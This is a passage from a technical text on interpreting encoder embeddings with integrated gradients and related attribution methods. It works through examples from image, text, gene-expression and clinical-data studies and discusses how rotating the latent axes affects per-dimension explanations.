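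3 × (1, 1) − 3 × (2, −1) = (−3, 6).

Feature x₂ made the new patient resemble the first patient more than the second, while x₁ had the opposite effect. However, the label-free importance was higher for x₁ (4) than for x₂ (1).

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA with integrated gradients by starting from blurred images, restoring the highest-scoring pixels first, and tracking the predicted probability of the corpus class. On X-rays of bones, COCOA averaged 0.807 and a cosine version of label-free importance averaged 0.631. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, COCOA did slightly worse, with 0.386 against 0.403. A corpus of one example sometimes worked well, and adding examples beyond 20 made little difference.

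### Similarity between two inputs

Search engines and recommendation systems often compare two inputs through their embeddings. In a Siamese encoder, one network h embeds both texts, a and b, and the similarity score is the inner product h(a)·h(b). If we hold b fixed, the score is a function of a alone, and integrated gradients can divide it among a's words. But we couldn't tell from a high attribution for "coffee" which part of b it matched. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* therefore divides the score among pairs of features, one from each text.

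The division follows from completeness. Suppose the baseline's embedding is zero. Then the embedding of a is the sum of its integrated Jacobians jᵢ(a), and the same goes for b. Multiplying out the two sums gives

h(a)·h(b) = Σᵢ Σₖ jᵢ(a)·jₖ(b),

so the score for the pair (i, k) is

Pᵢₖ = jᵢ(a)·jₖ(b).

In matrix form, this is P = A(a)ᵀA(b), where A(a) and A(b) are the attribution matrices of the two inputs. The pair score is large if the two features move their embeddings in similar directions and negative if they move them in opposite directions. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* derives the same formula less directly, using a double integral of the score's second derivatives.

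Comparing the input (2, 1) with itself gives this table:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| x₂ | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The row sums are the label-free scores. When the baseline embedding is zero, label-free importance is always an input's similarity to itself, divided among pairs of features and summed by row. The sums hide the two entries of −1, which show that x₁ and x₂ push the embedding in partly opposite directions.

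Real encoders rarely map any input to zero. The 2023 method uses a string of padding symbols as an arbitrary baseline and subtracts its embedding from every embedding, so that the baseline maps to zero. It also has to replace the cosine with the inner product, because the cosine is undefined for a zero vector. Both changes alter the model's scores, so the encoder needs further training. On a standard benchmark, the best adjusted model's rank correlation with the similarity ratings was 85.9 out of 100, compared with 87.6 for its unmodified counterpart.

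A text encoder represents each token, a word or part of a word, by hundreds of numbers. Summing the pair scores over these numbers gives one score for each pair of tokens. In one example, the scores linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee". Over a thousand pairs of sentences, nouns and verbs received most of the attribution. In one of the later layers, 38% of the pair scores were negative, as when "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence. At the final layer, 95% were positive.

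A short list of the strongest word pairs may look convincing while leaving out much of what determined the similarity score. The top 5% of pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so in many cases their total was far from the actual score. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 percentage points required at least 78% of all pairs.

Most of these results describe hidden layers rather than the original words. With 50 steps, the sum of the pair scores at layer 9 of the best model differed from the true total by about 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps for similar accuracy, and at the earliest layers even 2,500 weren't enough. But by layer 9, each token's vector also contains information from neighbouring tokens, so a score for "good" may partly reflect the effect of the "not" beside it.

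### Images and captions

In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) extended the method to pairs of different encoders and dropped the extra training. For CLIP models, they used a black image and a padding text as baselines and assumed that both have a similarity of about zero to everything, so the pair scores sum only approximately to the similarity. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), the approximate scores correlate well enough with the exact ones to be useful.

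Moeller and colleagues checked whether the image patch with the highest score for a word lay inside the box people had drawn around the object. For OpenAI's CLIP model on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, it did in 79.0% of cases. The best competing method reached 54.6%, and multiplying the embeddings of words and patches reached at most 38.1%.

These percentages depend on the model as well as on the attribution method. A version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset reached 63.3%, which rose to 83.2% after further training on COCO captions. The attribution method and photographs were the same both times, so the improvement must come from the model. Results also varied between objects. In the LAION model before the further training, an average of 92% of the positive score for "sheep" fell inside the box, compared with 7% for "snowboard".

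No map of a single input could show the negative scores. When a photograph contained two objects that the caption mentioned, a word's score for its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and its score for the other object was negative in 65.6%. The model often counted mismatches against the caption as well as matches in its favour. It did worse with objects that usually appear together, such as those in a bathroom or on a baseball field. Such scenes made up about half of the failures that Moeller and colleagues examined by hand. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* uses the same kind of scores for words and patches to predict where people prefer to look.

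### When to merge the rows

A summary is better for comparing encoders. Latent dimension 12 of one network has no counterpart in another, so individual rows can't be matched, but the summary for each network has a label-free score for every pixel of the same image. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared maps of such scores, computed with a relative of integrated gradients, for encoders trained on handwritten digits to reconstruct images, remove noise from them, fill in missing parts, or classify them. The correlations between the maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The classifier's maps resembled those of the other three about as much as those three resembled one another, so training with labels changed which pixels mattered no more than switching between unsupervised tasks did.

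A summary is also the right explanation when the next program combines the embedding's dimensions in the same way. If a search engine ranks documents by inner product, the pair scores divide up that inner product, and the engine does not use the individual latent dimensions separately.

Merging can lose useful information when a latent dimension has a known meaning, like the one that Way and colleagues linked to extra copies of MYCN. Averaging its row with 49 others would obscure the genes behind that dimension, and label-free importance would give the row no weight for a patient whose value was zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar accept that merging may be inappropriate when the latent dimensions are designed to be interpretable. They examined the separate maps from autoencoders of that kind, found them hard to interpret, and concluded that merging them would lose nothing an analyst could have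 used. Their conclusion about those autoencoders doesn't cover a dimension whose meaning has been identified by other means, as with MYCN.

An analyst can often get both the combined scores and the separate attributions with little computation. Label-free importance takes m passes and shows which input features to examine. Forward-mode differentiation then gives the full column for any one of them in another m passes. In the small encoder, the column for x₂ is (1, −1), so x₂ moved both latent dimensions by a full unit. Its label-free score of 1 understates its role because the second effect cancelled half of the first.

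## Uses on gene-expression and clinical data

Gene-expression data suits per-dimension attribution because its input features are named genes, many with known functions, whereas a single pixel means little by itself. Some genes, called marker genes, are active mainly in one cell type and help to identify it. If several markers of the same cell type have large attributions for a latent dimension, an analyst has a first guess at what the dimension represents.

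### Explaining a plot

Biologists often start with a plot in which each dot is a cell, and cells with similar gene activity lie close together. MEDALLION's substitute for t-SNE is an encoder f that predicts a cell's position zᵢ from its gene activity xᵢ. Jung and colleagues train it by minimising the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions:

(1/n) × Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − zᵢ‖².

A gene's score for a cell is the sum of its absolute integrated gradients for the two coordinates. The encoder can also place cells that weren't in the original plot, and their positions can be explained in the same way. The method should work for UMAP, another plotting program, but all three experiments copy t-SNE plots.

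A perfect copy could realistically use the wrong genes, because genes that work together often rise and fall together. If two genes have identical activity in every cell, an encoder could place the cells correctly using only the first gene, only the second, or half of each. For a cell where both genes and the coordinate have the value 4, the attributions from a zero baseline would be (4, 0), (0, 4) or (2, 2). Comparing the copy with the plot can't show which of these is closest to what t-SNE did.

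The first experiment used images of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels. Jung and colleagues compared their pixel scores with those from two classifiers trained on the digit labels. The classifiers were a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) with 97% accuracy and a neural network with 99% accuracy, which they also explained with integrated gradients. The table gives the average correlation for individual images. BIR and LIMEADE are earlier methods that fit simple models to small neighbourhoods of a plot.

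| Explanation of the plot | Correlation with the forest's scores | Correlation with the neural classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Copied encoder | 0.355 | 0.377 |
| Copied encoder, trained with a decoder | 0.291 | 0.342 |
| BIR | 0.114 | −0.010 |
| LIMEADE | 0.040 | −0.016 |

The copied encoders did much better than the older methods. The comparison with the neural classifier favours them because both use the same attribution method, but they also did better in the comparison with the forest. A correlation below 0.4 is modest, though it isn't clear how high it should be, because the pixels that best distinguish digits may not be the ones that determined t-SNE's layout.

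Individual mistakes were more informative. Two handwritten 1s were placed among the 2s, and their attributions highlighted pixels that are typical of a 2 but not of a 1. The method is well suited to explaining why a point lies where it does, because that is a question about the coordinates themselves.

The second experiment used immune cells from a melanoma study, with 6,912 genes. For B cells, which form their own region of the plot, the ten highest-scoring genes included the markers CD79B and MS4A1. Natural killer cells have no distinct region, yet their top ten included two standard markers, NKG7 and GNLY. Jung and colleagues conclude that the embedding retains this gene information, but that doesn't follow, because two cells at the same point of the plot have the same coordinates even if their attributions differ. The scores may show how natural killer cells reached their position, but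 the position alone doesn't identify them as natural killer cells.

The third dataset had 23,800 cells from the mouse cortex. The top genes matched known markers for two groups of neurons and for oligodendrocytes, which insulate nerve fibres, but not for astrocytes, another type of supporting cell. The astrocytes' scores were so low that Jung and colleagues had to combine them by rank, and the resulting top ten contained no consistent markers. A decoder trained alongside the encoder also reconstructed astrocytes poorly, so Jung and colleagues advise caution with cells that have high reconstruction error. This error is a helpful warning because it doesn't require knowing the markers in advance.

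### Genes behind an autoencoder's dimensions

An autoencoder doesn't need a copy, because its own encoder has gradients. In *Interpretable deep recommender system model for prediction of kinase inhibitor efficacy*, Koras, Kizling and colleagues (2021) explained two encoders inside DEERS, a network that predicts how well a drug works against a line of laboratory cancer cells. The first encoder takes how strongly each of 74 drugs binds to 294 kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs block, and compresses this into ten latent dimensions. The second compresses 241 features of each of 922 cell lines, such as gene activity, mutations and tissue of origin, into another ten. A further network predicts the drug response from all twenty dimensions.

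Koras and colleagues computed integrated gradients for every latent dimension and averaged them over the drugs or cell lines. They then grouped the features by the dimensions they affected. The group for dimension 3 of the cell-line encoder, for example, included the activity of 18 genes, including EGFR and MET, and six tissue types. The groups for different dimensions hardly overlapped, and Koras and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the dimensions depend on different features.

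The clustering exaggerates this separation because it normally puts each feature in only one group. Training also penalised covariance between the latent dimensions, but uncorrelated dimensions can still share inputs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and have equal variance, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are uncorrelated even though each depends on both inputs.

Averaging signed attributions over a dataset can also hide a feature's influence. Koras and colleagues standardised the gene-activity and drug features to have a mean of zero. In a linear encoder with a zero baseline, the signed attributions of such a feature average to zero, however large its weight. Averaging the absolute values of the attributions avoids this.

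The attributions couldn't reveal much about biological processes, because the encoder's inputs covered only kinases, known drug targets and tissue types. Koras and colleagues instead interpreted the dimensions by correlating each one with the activity of 17,419 genes, most of which were not among the encoder's inputs. This linked dimension 2, for instance, to DNA replication and cell division. Only 12 of the 67 processes they found were associated with more than one dimension. Correlation can connect a dimension to anything measured, but it doesn't show that the encoder used it. Attribution shows which inputs the encoder used, but it can't connect a dimension to anything outside those inputs.

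The attributions matched medical knowledge most clearly when they explained the predicted drug response rather than a latent dimension. For dabrafenib, a melanoma drug that targets a mutant form of the protein BRAF, the two most important cell-line features were a BRAF mutation and skin as the tissue of origin.

Averaging over a whole dataset can also blur the different roles a dimension plays in different cells. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced CONCORD, an encoder for single-cell data, in *Revealing a coherent cell-state landscape across single-cell datasets with CONCORD*. Its tutorial recommends averaging attributions within one cell type and interpreting only the latent dimensions that are strongly active there. In the tutorial's example, the attributions for helper T cells identified one set of genes typical of cells that haven't yet encountered an infection, including LEF1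 and CCR7, and another typical of memory cells, including CD40LG and KLRB1. The cell-type labels didn't distinguish these two subtypes.

The tutorial describes its calculation only as gradient-based attribution. Other work from 2026 uses gradient times input, which is faster but less reliable. Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez applied it to each of the 30 latent dimensions of their glioblastoma encoder. They averaged the absolute scores over patients, summed them across the dimensions and kept the 30 genes with the highest totals.

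They had also grouped the patients by these 30 numbers together with 30 more from tissue images. One group had 150 patients with a median survival of 454 days, and the other had 8 patients with a median of 138 days. The gene scores come from the whole cohort, so they rank genes by their influence on the embedding, not by how well they explain the difference between the two groups. Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez regard the findings as hypotheses to test.

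### Which dimensions matter

A list of genes for every latent dimension doesn't show which dimensions deserve attention. Principal component analysis ranks its dimensions by how much of the variation in the data they explain. Janizek, Spiro and colleagues (2023), in *PAUSE*, produce a similar ranking for autoencoders by applying integrated gradients to the decoder. They treat the latent dimensions as inputs and the reconstruction error as the output:

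L(z) = ‖x − g(z)‖².

Here x is the original input, which stays fixed, and g is the decoder. For example, the small encoder can be paired with the decoder x̂₁ = ½h₁ + h₂ and x̂₂ = ½h₁. For the input (2, 1), the error is 2² + 1² = 5 at the embedding (0, 0) and zero at the actual embedding, (2, 1). At a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the slopes of the error are −3(1 − α) for h₁ and −4(1 − α) for h₂, which average −1.5 and −2 along the line. Multiplying these averages by the distances, 2 and 1, gives attributions of −3 and −2, so h₁ removes 3 units of the error and h₂ removes 2.

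The rows of the attribution matrix, (1, 1) for h₁ and (2, −1) for h₂, show which inputs moved each dimension, while the error attributions measure how much each dimension reduces the decoder's error. A dimension that the decoder ignores would get an error attribution of zero, even if thousands of genes moved it. The error attributions also don't depend on the units of each dimension. If we multiply h₁ by 10 and divide its decoder weights by 10, its error attribution is still −3.

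Janizek and colleagues expect every latent dimension to reduce the error, reasoning that more information should never make a reconstruction worse. This expectation can fail when one dimension corrects another. For example, if the decoder computes h₁ − h₂, the correct output is 1, and the embedding is (2, 1), then the attributions are −2 and +1. The positive attribution makes the second dimension appear harmful, although removing it would change the reconstruction from 1 to 2.

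Janizek and colleagues used both directions on autoencoders whose latent dimensions each represent a known biological pathway. Each gene connects only to the pathways it belongs to, according to a public database. They then used the error attributions to rank the pathways. When they replaced the values of the top-ranked pathways with averages, the reconstruction error rose faster than with four alternative rankings on all three main datasets. This is reassuring but not surprising, since the ranking and the test are both based on reconstruction error.

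One of the datasets contained blood cells, about half of them treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. The top ten pathways ranked by error attributions included three for interferon or related immune signalling. A ranking that used the treatment labels also had those three in its top ten, along with the response to a different interferon, interferon-γ. That pathway helped distinguish treated cells from untreated ones but explained little of the overall variation. An analyst who relies on error attributions could therefore miss some differences between two known groups.

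Attribution in the other direction, from genes to a latent dimension, helped where several dimensions had the same name. In a network trained on T cells, four dimensions represented signalling by the T-cell receptor, and the same two genes, PTPRC and PTPN22, had the highest scores for all four, but the signs of the scores distinguished the dimensions. PTPRC raised the first dimension and PTPN22 lowered it, while both genes lowered the second. Ranking the genes by absolute attribution would have hidden this difference. Only the second dimension separated cells whose receptors the experimenters had stimulated from the rest.

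Choi, Li and Quon (2023), in *siVAE*, argue that analysts should explain the decoder even when they want to know which genes a dimension represents. They worked with variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a range of plausible embeddings for each cell. The encoder and decoder attributions differed strongly. The researchers favor the decoder because it defines how positions in latent space correspond to gene activity, while the encoder only estimates each cell's position.

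This is a good argument if the question is how gene activity changes along a dimension. But someone who groups cells by their embeddings needs to know which measurements determine a particular cell's position, and the encoder's attributions describe that. So a list of "the genes for dimension 7" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the dimension was the target or the source of the attributions.

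### From latent rules to clinical rules

Doctors can't use a rule about latent dimensions unless someone translates it into measurements. Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, trained encoders on patient records and outcomes, then fitted decision trees to the embeddings. One resulting rule predicts diabetes if z₅ is above 0.44 and z₁₁ is at most −0.21. To translate it, they scored each numerical measurement by the absolute value of gradient times input, averaged over the latent dimensions in the rule. They combined these scores with the network's attention weights, which also cover categories such as sex. They then used the five top-scoring measurements to fit a small tree that predicts which patients meet the latent rule. This tree gave the rule that blood glucose is above 127.5 mg/dL and body mass index is above 29.8.

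They tested 80 such rules on six datasets. Each score below is the average of a rule's accuracy on people who have the outcome and its accuracy on people who don't, so guessing scores 0.5. The raw-data rules come from trees fitted directly to the measurements.

| Dataset | Raw-data rule | Latent rule | Translated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 768 patients | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Heart disease | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
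| Adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare nerve disease | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Income in a census | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| Diabetes, national survey | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

The translated rules beat the raw-data rules on five datasets. However, 67 of the 80 translated rules also scored higher than the latent rules they came from. A faithful translation would select the same patients as the latent rule and get the same score, so the two rules must disagree about many patients. Part of the gain probably comes from coverage, since the translated rules applied to 15–40% of patients and the latent rules to only 5–15%. The translated rules may be useful predictors, but their accuracy isn't evidence that the attributions correctly explained the latent dimensions. On heart disease, the translation lost most of the latent rule's accuracy.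 Lotfian Delouee and colleagues say this happened because it reduced a pattern of many measurements to two conditions.

They also point out that the translated rules use measurements doctors already recognise as important. For diabetes, glucose, body mass index and age ranked highest with embeddings of 16, 32, 64 and 128 dimensions, so the result didn't depend on one trained network. For heart disease, the translated rule predicts disease when the maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace, is at most 1.4. But more ST depression during exercise is a standard warning sign of coronary disease, so the rule uses the right measurement in the wrong direction. Perhaps the labels were reversed somewhere. Checking only whether the measurements are familiar wouldn't catch the mistake, and neither would absolute attributions, because they have no sign.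 Lotfian Delouee and colleagues list integrated gradients among the methods to try next.

### What known markers prove

Finding known markers in a list of attributions is reassuring, but an encoder that has learned nothing can pass the same test. Suppose that we standardise every gene's activity to have a mean of zero, and that a latent dimension is simply the sum of all the genes:

h = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.

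With a baseline of zero, each gene's attribution is its standardised activity. The top genes for B cells are then those most active in B cells compared with other cells, which is roughly what defines a B-cell marker. The list would look excellent even though this dimension treats every gene alike. An analyst could get the same list without a network by comparing B cells with the rest, a standard technique called differential expression analysis. Jung and colleagues say their method shouldn't replace that analysis.

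A better test checks whether the scores contain more than gene activity, for example by comparing the highest-scoring genes with the genes whose activity changes most. Meimetis, Pullen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *AutoTransOP*, for a network that translates the effects of drugs from one cell line to another. The two lists overlapped by less than about 20%, even with 1,000 genes in each. Those scores explained the translated gene activity, not single latent dimensions, but the comparison would work equally well for a dimension. The astrocytes in the mouse data presumably expressed their markers like any other cell type, so the failure to find them suggests that MEDALLION's scores don't merely repeat the input either.

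In a more convincing test, Janizek and colleagues removed the interferon pathways from their network for the treated blood cells and added four latent dimensions connected to every gene. The 50 top-scoring genes for each of these dimensions pointed to the missing interferon response. When they instead removed a pathway unrelated to interferon, the top genes for the extra dimensions didn't point to any pathway. The cells were the same both times, so the difference must have come from what the networks had learned.

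Laboratory experiments can test whether the highlighted genes matter, but this is different from testing the attributions. In brain tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease, the top-ranked dimension in PAUSE belonged to the pathway by which cells use oxygen to produce energy. Four of its 20 top genes encode parts of Complex I, a group of proteins at the start of that process. Janizek and colleagues then reduced the activity of 13 corresponding genes in worms that produce a toxic human protein linked to the disease. Each reduction delayed the worms' paralysis. The attributions led to this striking result about Complex I, but the dimension could only use genes from its own pathway, so Complex I genes were likely to appear in the list anyway. A comparison with low-scoring genes from the same pathway would have tested the attributions more directly.

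Another way to check the scores, without relying on well-known genes, is to test how well the top-scoring genes predict the rest. *Mining influential genes based on deep learning* used DeepLIFT to score about 22,000 genes by their effect on an autoencoder's 100 latent dimensions. The highest-scoring genes predicted the activity of the remaining genes more accurately than an established set of the same size. The selected genes therefore carry a lot of information, but a different selection could do as well if many genes vary together.

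Known markers are least useful for checking the unfamiliar genes, which would interest a biologist most. If two of the top ten genes for a dimension are known markers, they don't show whether the other eight are discoveries, genes that vary along with the markers, or errors. To test whether attributions recover the right inputs, researchers need data for which they already know those inputs, usually because they generated the data themselves.

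## Whether a single latent dimension has a meaning

A list of genes for latent dimension 7 is useful only if dimension 7 is a sensible thing to explain, and arguably it often isn't. Many training objectives are unchanged when the whole embedding is rotated, so they don't favor any one set of axes. But rotation changes the rows of the attribution matrix, because each row belongs to an axis. A row may therefore accurately explain an axis that training produced by chance.

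### Which embeddings can rotate

A rotation replaces the embedding h with Rh, where R is a square matrix that satisfies RᵀR = I and I is the identity matrix. This condition also allows reflections and swaps of axes. All of these maps preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them.

Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that rotating an encoder's output leaves an autoencoder unchanged only if the decoder undoes the rotation. This is easy when the encoder ends and the decoder begins with plain weighted sums, because their weights can absorb R and its inverse. Turning the axes of the small encoder by 45 degrees gives

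k₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2
k₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

The decoder from earlier, x̂₁ = ½h₁ + h₂ and x̂₂ = ½h₁, then becomes

x̂₁ = (3k₁ + k₂)/(2√2)
x̂₂ = (k₁ − k₂)/(2√2).

At the input (2, 1), the rotated embedding is (3, −1)/√2, and the new decoder turns it back into (2, 1). Each input has the same reconstruction error with either pair of axes, so the error gives no reason to prefer one pair. If the training objective depends only on distances or inner products between embeddings, the rotation leaves it unchanged, and nothing needs to undo the rotation.

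Some networks do have preferred axes. An encoder that ends in a ReLU can't output negative numbers, so it couldn't produce k₂, which is negative at (2, 1). Principal component analysis also fixes its axes, because it ranks its dimensions. The popular training algorithm Adam may also favour some axes, even when the objective doesn't, because it adjusts the step size of each weight separately.

It is unclear how often individual units of a network match recognisable concepts. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites several studies that found such units, one that found random directions just as interpretable, and a later argument that the answer depends on the network's design.

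### What a rotation changes

By linearity, the new rows are the same mixtures of the old rows, (1, 1) and (2, −1), as the new dimensions are of the old dimensions:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 3/√2 | 0 | 3/√2 |
| k₂ | 1/√2 | −2/√2 | −1/√2 |

(Flipping the second axis as well would make its row (−1, 2)/√2.)

The second input, x₂, now gets zero attribution for the first dimension, k₁, although k₁ still depends on it. The slope of h₁ + h₂ with respect to x₂ is x₁ − 1, which equals 2α − 1 on the line from the baseline. This is negative on the first half of the line and positive on the second, so the contributions cancel. They don't cancel for the input (3, 1), where x₂ gets an attribution of 0.5/√2.

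A different axis, (2h₁ − h₂)/√5, has the row (0, 3)/√5, so the other input, x₁, gets zero attribution. If an embedding has at least two dimensions, any chosen input feature has zero attribution on an axis at right angles to its integrated Jacobian, which is the feature's column in the attribution matrix. A zero in one row is therefore poor evidence that the encoder ignores a feature. A column of zeros is better evidence, because it stays zero under every rotation.

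### What survives

Write jᵢ for the integrated Jacobian of feature i. A rotation turns it into Rjᵢ, whose squared length is

‖Rjᵢ‖² = jᵢᵀRᵀRjᵢ = jᵢᵀjᵢ = ‖jᵢ‖².

So the Euclidean length of each column stays the same. For the small encoder, the columns (1, 2) and (1, −1) have lengths √5 and √2, and the rotated columns, (3, 1)/√2 and (0, −2)/√2, have the same lengths.

The label-free score of feature i is the inner product of the embedding with jᵢ. A rotation acts on both vectors, so

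(Rh(x))·(Rjᵢ) = h(x)ᵀRᵀRjᵢ = h(x)·jᵢ.

With the rotated numbers, the scores are

(3/√2) × (3, 0)/√2 − (1/√2) × (1, −2)/√2 = (4, 1),

as before. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this without using the columns. They show that the inner product h(x)·h(u) is the same function of u after the rotation, so every linear attribution method gives the same scores, not only integrated gradients.

Rotating the embedding can change sums of absolute values. For x₁ the sum falls from 3 to 2.83, and for x₂ from 2 to 1.41. The order of the two inputs stays the same here, but a rotation can also change it. The gene that moves one of 50 latent dimensions by 5 has a sum of 5, and the gene that moves all 50 by 0.2 has a sum of 10, so the second gene ranks higher. If we rotate the embedding until one axis points along the second gene's column, that gene's sum falls to the length of its column, 1.41. The first gene's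 sum can't fall below the length of its own column, which is 5, so the ranking reverses.

The Euclidean length is therefore a safer summary than the mean absolute value when the axes are arbitrary, but it protects only against rotation. A flexible decoder can also undo stretching or bending of the latent space, which changes the columns' lengths.

### Does an arbitrary axis lack meaning?

A latent dimension can have a meaning even if nothing in training favored its axis over a rotated one. The evidence linking Way and colleagues' dimension 12 to extra copies of MYCN would be just as good if the axis had arisen by chance.

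An axis can also matter because a later model treats it individually. The decision trees of Lotfian Delouee and colleagues treat z₅ differently from a mixture of z₅ and z₁₁, so the row for z₅ helps to explain the trees' decisions. Without evidence of either kind, an analyst has no good reason to name a dimension after the features at the top of its row.

### Disentangled models

Another reply is to train a network so that its axes are meaningful from the start. Disentangled models are designed so that each latent dimension responds to one factor of variation in the data, such as the size of a shape. Many are variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a mean and a spread for each latent dimension. The decoder rebuilds the input from a random draw from these distributions. Training penalises the encoder when the distributions depart from a standard normal distribution, with the penalty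 weighted by a number called beta. Because the encoder adds noise to each dimension separately, it usually cannot produce a rotated version of the same embedding, so the axes are no longer interchangeable.

Bertolini and colleagues expected the attribution maps of disentangled dimensions to overlap little, though they conceded that two independent dimensions can have very similar maps for a given input. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether stronger disentanglement separates the maps. They used two types of model, the beta-VAE and the TC-VAE, which specifically penalises statistical dependence between the dimensions. They trained each type 20 times at each of three beta values (1, 5 and 10), giving 120 models per dataset. The models had three latent dimensions for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and six for dSprites, a dataset of computer-generated shapes.

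The maps came from Gradient SHAP, a method related to integrated gradients that averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input, with some noise added. The baseline was black, and the target was the mean that the encoder outputs for each dimension. The average correlation between the maps of every pair of dimensions was calculated for each model. If disentanglement separates the maps, this average should fall as beta rises.

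On MNIST, the overlap barely fell as beta increased (Spearman's rank correlation of −0.15). On dSprites, it rose with beta (correlation of 0.43).

For each dataset, they also examined the model with the least overlap. On dSprites this was a TC-VAE with beta at 1, the weakest setting. One of its dimensions depended on the interior of a square in one image but only on the edges of a similar square in another. In the MNIST model, a dimension responded to one digit but hardly at all to a similar one.

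Crabbé and van der Schaar trace the dSprites result to the shapes' edges, which reveal both position and size. A simpler case shows how complete the overlap can be. Suppose the two input features are the coordinates of a bar's left and right edges, l and r, and an encoder computes the true factors exactly:

position = (l + r)/2
size = r − l.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are (l/2, r/2) for position and (−l, r) for size. For a bar from 2 to 6, they are (1, 3) and (−2, 6). For every bar, the size map is twice the position map, apart from the sign. This encoder is perfectly disentangled, yet a display of absolute attributions would show two identical maps.

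The experiment is limited by its use of beta as the measure of disentanglement. A high beta doesn't guarantee that each dimension represents one factor, and it can make a network stop using some dimensions. But the example of the bar doesn't depend on beta, and it shows that disentangled dimensions can have clear meanings that their maps don't show. A more direct way to find out which dimension tracks size is to change the size of a shape and see which number changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that anyone who wants distinct maps should train for them directly by placing constraints on the maps.

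### Directions learned from examples

An analyst can compute attributions for any direction v in latent space, not only for the network's own axes. The projection v·h(x) is a single number, and by linearity its attributions are the sum of the attribution matrix's rows, weighted by the entries of v. A concept vector is a direction chosen to represent something a person can name, such as stripes. In *ConEx* (2026), it is the mean embedding of examples that show the concept minus the mean embedding of examples that show other concepts.

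Suppose that inputs with some property have a mean embedding of (3, 3) in the small encoder, and inputs without it have a mean of (2, 1). The concept vector is (1, 2), and the attributions at (2, 1) are

(1, 1) + 2 × (2, −1) = (5, −1).

The attributions sum to 4, the change in v·h from the baseline. If we rotate the embedding, both means rotate with it, and so does v, the vector between them. The inner product v·h therefore stays the same, and so do the attributions. The examples fix the direction, so the argument from rotation no longer applies.

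The harder problem is whether the direction represents the intended concept. Many concept vectors are the weights of a probe, a simple classifier that separates embeddings with the concept from those without it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. With 50 positive and 50 negative images for each concept, the probes had an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

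They then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object. Although this probe never saw an example of the concept, it detected the real object with 74% accuracy. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Some similarity was inevitable because the false positives had scored highly along the first direction. Still, the second probe's accuracy shows that a probe can be fairly accurate by detecting things that merely accompany the concept.

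Attribution helped to show what those things were. A probe's output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant b, so it divides exactly among the positions in the layer's H by W grid. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues gave each position

b/(HW) + Σ_c v_c z_c,

where z_c is the activation of channel c at that position and v_c is its weight. The scores sum to the probe's output, which is completeness again, and can be enlarged to fit the photograph. For "car", the ordinary probe often highlighted wheels and road. For "building", it often highlighted the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Replacing the probe with a difference of means didn't help much, since the two kinds of vector gave nearly indistinguishable visualisations. Training a probe to match outlines drawn around the objects reduced the influence of the background.

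The attributions in these maps are useful because the analyst already has a hypothesis about what the direction means, and the map can contradict it. With an unnamed latent dimension, the analyst has no such hypothesis to test.

### Locating concepts

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how well attributions for concept vectors match the places where people see the concept. They divided images and texts into tokens and used nine attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to explain the average cosine similarity between the tokens' embeddings and a target vector. The target was either the concept vector itself or the average embedding of the few tokens in the same input that matched the concept vector most strongly.

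The table gives results for integrated gradients on one of Meta's Llama models, with concept vectors from linear classifiers. The score is F1, which penalizes both missed regions and false ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. The "direct" column uses only each token's own match with the concept vector, without attribution.

| Dataset | Direct | Integrated gradients, concept vector | Integrated gradients, input-specific target |
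|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, computer-generated scenes | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| COCO, photographs | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Pascal, photographs | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| OpenSurfaces, photographs | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PERSUADE, student essays | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The input-specific target was better every time. It is a step towards label-free importance, which uses the input's own embedding as the direction. But on two of the five datasets, integrated gradients did much worse than simply looking at where the concept was active.

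These scores don't measure how faithful the attributions are. If a network recognises a person partly from the kitchen around them, a correct map should mark the kitchen, which F1 will count as an error. The direct scores show where the concept is active, while the attributions show which parts of the input made it active.

### From concept to concept

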